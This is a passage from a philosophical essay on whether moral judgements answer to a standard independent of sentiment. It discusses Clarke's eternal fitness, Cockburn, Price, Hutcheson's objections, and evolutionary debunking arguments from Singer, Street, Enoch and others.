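The woman and her neighbour, though, disagree about how much it matters to ask people at all, not about a borderline number of days. One might object that Gamester makes far too many serious questions indeterminate, including abortion and eating meat. He replies that people can disagree for a lifetime without disagreeing fundamentally. A disagreement is fundamental in his sense only if no improvement could bring the two sides together, and he suspects that in most real disputes someone lacks information, sensitivity or coherence. If fundamental disagreements turn out to be common, he thinks they would undermine ordinary moral argument whether or not we called the questions indeterminate.

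Even Gamester doesn't allow the woman every doubt she might want. If she supposes that expressivism is false, she can suppose that all her possible improvements favour a false judgement, since on a realist theory her best efforts might miss some moral facts. But she can't make sense of this possibility if she assumes that expressivism is true. Gamester argues that she doesn't need to, because someone who took it seriously would have no reason to inquire at all.

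His solution works best between people who respect each other's ways of judging. The woman thinks that the villagers who drive out strangers are insensitive. Suppose she would still think so after any amount of inquiry. She can then exclude their outlooks and conclude that driving strangers out is determinately wrong. But one of the villagers may admire loyalty more than sensitivity and consider her a worse judge than himself. He can exclude her outlook by the same rule and conclude that driving strangers out is determinately right. Gamester would say that her reasons for excluding the villager are principled, and by her standards they are, but the villager would say the same about his reasons for excluding her.

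## Whether a standard independent of sentiment would do better

If there were a truth about how to treat strangers that did not depend on what anyone felt, the woman and the villager could not both be right, and it wouldn't matter whose outlook each of them excluded. Burnet wanted a truth of this kind when he demanded a test for the moral sense. The rationalists of his time thought they could explain what such truths are like and how people come to know them.

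### Eternal fitness

Samuel Clarke, the English clergyman whose moral theory Burnet followed, defended the best-known version in his Boyle Lectures of 1705. He held that things have different natures and so stand in different relations to one another, and that some ways of acting fit these relations while others don't. For example, it is fitter for all people to promote everyone's welfare than to contrive everyone's ruin. Sheridan (2007), in *The Metaphysical Morality of Francis Hutcheson*, quotes Clarke's claim that denying this is like denying that a square is double a triangle of equal base and height. Anyone who understands the shapes can see that the square is double the triangle, whatever she feels about them.

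Clarke's main targets were people who thought that laws or contracts create morality. As Boeker explains, Clarke argued that if nothing were good or evil before there were laws, no law could be better than another, and there would have been no reason to make any. A similar argument works against sentimentalists. If nothing is right or wrong before people approve or disapprove, no moral sense can be morally better than another. Hutcheson said this about a sense that approves of benevolence and one that approves of malice.

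Clarke could also explain moral mistakes. He thought people go wrong because their understanding is imperfect or depraved, or because interest or passion corrupts their will. On his view, a villager who drives out a stranger is wrong however many of his neighbours agree with him. He has either failed to see what someone without shelter needs from someone who has it, or has seen it and let his dislike prevail.

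In *Remarks upon some Writers in the Controversy* (1743), the philosopher and playwright Catharine Trotter Cockburn argued that fitness depends on what exists. God was free to choose which creatures to make, but once he had made creatures that feel pain, he could not make it good to hurt them for no reason, because the unfitness of doing so follows from their nature. If he had made different creatures, they might have had different duties. She also thought that gratitude to a benefactor is fit even when nobody gains by it.

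A standard of this kind can take feelings into account and still be independent. The stranger's misery in the ditch is one of the facts that make it wrong to drive her out. According to Clarke and Cockburn, it would be wrong whether or not anyone disapproved.

### Judging first and feeling afterwards

Tilley explains that Burnet's comparison with mathematics also reflected his view that reason first judges an action good or bad, and the judgement then pleases or displeases us. If so, the woman could check her disapproval of the magistrate as she would check a sum. She may feel satisfied with a wrong total, but she can add up the column again. If she doubts a rule of arithmetic, she can trace it back to principles that she can't doubt once she understands them.

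Cockburn found support for this order in the experience of guilt. Edmund Law had based the obligation to follow our moral sense on the uneasiness we feel when we go against it. She replied that the uneasiness is a consequence of the obligation, because we condemn ourselves only when we judge that we have violated an obligation. This is a good objection to Law. If a clerk's guilt were what made it wrong to take a bribe, he could remove the wrong by dulling his guilt with alcohol.

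But people can feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Suppose one of the imaginary villagers shelters a stranger and then feels guilty about betraying his neighbours. He judges that he has broken an obligation, but most of us would say that he had no such obligation. So Cockburn's argument shows that guilt involves a judgement about what we owe, but not that the judgement is true.

Richard Price, a Welsh dissenting minister, gave a fuller account of moral knowledge in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). Hutcheson had learned from John Locke that reason can compare and combine ideas but can't produce new simple ones, which must come from a sense. Since Hutcheson thought moral approval was simple, he concluded that we need a moral sense. Price agreed that our ideas of right and wrong are simple, but denied that only the senses can supply simple ideas. For instance,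 we see one ball strike another and the second move, but we don't see that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. Price thought the understanding perceives this principle by itself, and perceives right and wrong in the same way.

Price then asked his readers to consider whether, when they judge that ingratitude is wrong, they think they are describing an effect it has on them or something true of ingratitude. He thought the answer was obviously the second, and that the feelings which accompany such judgements are only effects of the judgements.

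The first part of his case is stronger, because it removes Hutcheson's reason for thinking that the source of moral ideas must be a sense. It won't persuade a follower of Hume, though, because Hume argued that our idea of causal necessity comes from a feeling of expectation. The appeal to our own minds is weaker, since blueness also seems to belong to the sky, and Hutcheson didn't think it did.

### What is an ultimate end fit for?

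Hutcheson said that he didn't mean to oppose Clarke's scheme, only to show that it was unintelligible without a moral sense. Sheridan largely accepts this, because Hutcheson and Clarke both believed that God had designed human beings and the rest of nature to fit together. Boeker thinks this view overlooks a real disagreement, since Clarke seems to have held that relations exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, while Hutcheson held that they are ideas we form by comparing things.

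That disagreement matters less than it might seem. Hutcheson himself calls it "indisputable" that some actions naturally tend to cause pleasure and others pain, independently of anyone's fancy. His stronger objection is that such relations are morally neutral.

He starts with relations between lifeless things. Knowing these relations lets people change the things as they please, but if that were virtue, chemistry would be a virtue. Relations between things and people don't distinguish virtue from vice either. Poison is as fit for killing as corn is for feeding, and a sword bears the same relation to a hero's body as to a robber's. The same problem arises with how people affect one another. Compassion is fit for making others happy and unfit for making them miserable, while theft is the reverse. Every action is fit for something, so people can't use fitness to choose between actions until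 somebody has approved of an end.

Secrecy is fit for making a conspiracy succeed, but that doesn't make the secrecy good unless the conspiracy is good. Clarke's followers could reply that moral fitness belongs to ends, but they would then have to say that some ultimate end, such as the public good, is fit in itself. Hutcheson asks, "For what is it fit?" An ultimate end, by definition, isn't for anything further. He says that if "fit" stands for a simple idea, it must be the perception of some sense, and if it stands for a complex one, his opponents should define it.

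Some of them defined fitness as an action's agreement with the relations between agents, so he went through what "agreement" could mean. Two objects agree in size, a corollary agrees with a theorem, and food agrees with the body it nourishes or the palate it pleases. It would be absurd to say that paying a debt agrees with the relation between debtor and creditor in size or taste. He suspected his opponents meant that paying the debt pleases whoever observes it, which is his own theory.

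Henry Grove, who taught ethics to dissenting students in Taunton, held that ultimate ends are fit to be approved by all rational agents. Hutcheson replied that Grove meant only "discerned to be fit" by "approved", and so was saying that such ends are "fit to be perceived fit". This objection to Grove's wording is fair, but if approval is a feeling, his formula means that good ends merit that feeling, a view McDowell and others still defend.

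The argument about means and ends succeeds against anyone who hopes to derive morality from facts about cause and effect. Closing the well was a suitable way to save lives, and calling a meeting would have been a suitable way to give the villagers a say. The woman and her neighbour know both facts and still disagree.

### Taking fitness as basic

A rationalist can answer by refusing to say what an ultimate end is fit for. On this view, being fit for an end is a matter of cause and effect, but being fit without qualification is a basic moral quality that we can't define in other terms. Price said that we approve of some actions ultimately and can give no further reason. Hutcheson couldn't object to either claim, since he also thought that justification ends in something we approve of without a further reason, and that simple ideas can't be defined. He could only insist that simple ideas come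 from a sense, which Price had disputed.

A similar problem arises in logic. In a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from the others. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another. At some point a reasoner has to see that the conclusion follows. Hutcheson's question no more shows that morality rests on a feeling than the tortoise's demand shows that logic does.

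This makes basic fitness a respectable idea, but it is still harder to recognise than the validity of an argument. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion contradicts himself, but a villager who denies that strangers matter does so only if he also holds that everyone matters.

Basic fitnesses can also conflict. Price admitted that when duties conflict, it can be very hard to tell what is right. The woman and her neighbour might both find it self-evident that people should save lives and consult those they govern. But to judge the magistrate, they need to know how much each duty counts, and they may not find any answer self-evident.

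### Singer's sorting of intuitions

Peter Singer, who complained that reflective equilibrium can preserve prejudice, proposed in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) to sort moral intuitions by their origins. He drew on brain scans by Joshua Greene and his colleagues. They found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing someone off the footbridge than when they considered diverting the trolley with a switch. We can set out his argument like this:

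1. Most people's aversion to pushing comes from an emotional response that evolved when human beings could only hurt one another at close range.
2. Evolution favoured this response because it helped our ancestors to survive and have children, not because it was accurate about right and wrong.
3. So the aversion gives us no reason to think that pushing is worse than using the switch.
4. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one doesn't come from a response of this kind. It is more like a rational intuition.
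5. So when the two conflict, we should follow the judgement about numbers.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looked. Greene's team also reported that people who approved of harming someone directly took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a small number of the stories accounted for that pattern.

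Selim Berker argued in the same year that Singer's argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only recently. Nearly everyone agrees, but Singer could have made this moral judgement without brain scans. People who object to pushing the man off the bridge usually say that it uses his body as a tool, not that the method is old. To dismiss that reason, Singer has to argue that it is a bad one.

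Berker is right that a feeling's origin doesn't by itself show that the feeling is wrong, but the second premise still has some force. If the woman learns that she disapproves of the magistrate only because his voice resembles a cruel uncle's, she should stop counting her disapproval as evidence against him. She might still be right about him, but she would need another reason to think so. Singer treats the aversion to pushing the same way, so his argument depends on the fourth premise, that the judgement about numbers has a better origin.

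He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended a broader version of this premise in 2012. They took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. They argued that evolution would favour people who cared about their relatives and allies, but would hardly favour equal concern for strangers, and concluded that we grasp the principle by reason. In their view, we evolved the ability to reason because it was useful, but it also lets us discover truths in physics and mathematics that were of no use to our ancestors. They trust an intuition if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if no plausible account explains it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track truth.

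Guy Kahane objected that the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. Singer would say that it includes freedom from pain, but our conviction that pain is bad is about as easy to explain by evolution as any we have, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon die. If we discount that conviction too, we are left with equal concern for everyone's good but don't know what is good for them.

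People in pain seem to know directly that their own pain is bad. But the villagers know what it is like to be cold and wet, and still see no reason to let the stranger in. Singer's principle is supposed to supply that reason, and sympathy might explain why the principle appeals to us. Hume and Smith described how people come to feel for those further away, and someone who has gone through this process may find impartiality self-evident. Singer could answer that the origin of the feeling doesn't matter if the principle is true, but someone who objects to pushing can defend that objection in the same way.

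### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street applied this kind of argument to moral judgements in general in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues against realists who hold that some things are valuable independently of all our attitudes. She first claims that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Almost everyone thinks that the survival of one's own child is worth promoting and that one should return favours, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Charles Darwin had remarked that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

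Street then asks how this influence is related to the independent truths. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgements in directions that have nothing to do with what is really valuable, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were correct. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived the truth about value. Street thinks this is poor science. Noticing a tiger helped our ancestors because tigers eat people who don't run away, so we have to mention tigers to explain why it helped. But believing that one should feed one's child would lead to more surviving children whether or not the belief was true. We can explain why the belief spread by what it made people do, and adding an independent truth that the parents perceived doesn't improve the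 explanation.

Street herself holds that value depends on our attitudes. On this view, evolution helped to form those attitudes, so it didn't lead us towards or away from an independent truth about value. This removes the coincidence, but it brings back the problem of people whose attitudes are consistently cruel.

### What realists reply

Some realists reply that evolution supplied only rough tendencies, which we have since corrected by reflection. Street answers that when we reflect on one value judgement we have to rely on others, and evolution has influenced those too. If evolution has distorted all of them, reflection cannot correct the distortion.

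In 2010, David Enoch offered an explanation that avoids both sides of the dilemma. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution tends to make creatures value what helps them survive. So our values will roughly match the truth, even though evolution never tracked it, because both are connected with survival. He admits it is still partly luck that what evolution favours is good.

The obvious objection is that Enoch relies on one of the judgements in question. He can fairly respond that we can't defend our eyesight without relying on our senses either. But we can check sight against touch, and we can make predictions that could turn out false. Creatures with very different values could also argue as Enoch does. In some species of spider, the young eat their mother. If those spiders could do philosophy, they might start by assuming that it is good for mothers to die this way,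 and explain that evolution had luckily led them to believe it.

Realists may also appeal to necessity, as Clarke did. If it couldn't have been right to hurt someone for no reason, we needn't worry that the moral truth might have been different while our beliefs stayed the same. But we might still have had different beliefs about it, as Darwin's example suggests. Cockburn could say that creatures with the nature of bees would have had other duties. If those duties depended on what the bees approved of, however, her standard would no longer be independent of sentiment. If they depended on what hurt the bees, and their brothers could suffer, the bees might be wrong about their duties, and we would need some reason to think that our own beliefs had turned out right.

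Burnet's comparison with mathematics may help more. Our ancestors gained nothing from knowing truths about infinite sets, yet most people trust the mathematicians who prove them. In 2012, Justin Clarke-Doane argued that realists about mathematics face much the same evolutionary challenge as moral realists, so we can't use that challenge to reject only moral realism. A critic might answer that mathematics has helped physicists make accurate predictions, while a mistake about justice doesn't make a physical prediction fail or a bridge collapse. Even if Clarke-Doane is right, his comparison doesn't explain how we could know either mathematical or moral truths.

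David Copp accepts something close to tracking. He thinks that moral truths depend on what a society needs to function, including cooperation among its members. Groups that cooperate do better, so evolution could well have favoured people whose moral beliefs came close to those truths. This makes it much easier to see how people could know what is right. But the imaginary villagers cooperate closely and prosper, so Copp would have to show that their society needs to treat strangers better.

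### Having a standard and being able to use it

If Street's dilemma succeeds, it shows that people who believe in independent moral truths have little reason to trust their opinions about them. It doesn't prove that there are no such truths. A definite number of people drank from the well on the morning it closed, even if nobody counted them and nobody can find out now. Moral truths could be as definite and as hard to discover.

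Tilley separates two claims that the early rationalists made together. One is that actions are right because they are fit or agree with reason. The other is that we perceive this by reason. A person could accept only the first and hold that we detect fitness by feeling, as we detect a gas leak by smell. The standard would then be independent of sentiment, even though we would need sentiment to apply it.

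If there is an independent standard, we can say clearly what it would mean for everyone to be wrong. Suppose driving strangers out is unfit in Clarke's sense, but everyone approves of it and would still approve after every change they regarded as an improvement. They would all be mistaken, because their belief about strangers would be false. The woman can also suppose, without contradicting herself, that one of her own stable judgements is mistaken in this way, which Egan thought Blackburn's account prevented.

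To find out whether she is mistaken, the woman needs access to the standard. Burnet felt uneasy about a moral sense he couldn't test, but she can have the same doubt about her reason. If she says her principle is self-evident, the villager can say his is too. She could apply the conditions that Lazari-Radek and Singer propose, but she would have to judge who counts as a careful thinker, whether those who agree with her do so merely because they had the same upbringing, and which explanations of a conviction discredit it. Her answers will draw on her other beliefs, including some of the moral beliefs she wanted to check. So even if Clarke was right about fitness, she has to begin with her existing convictions and look for particular reasons to distrust them, much as she would if he was wrong.
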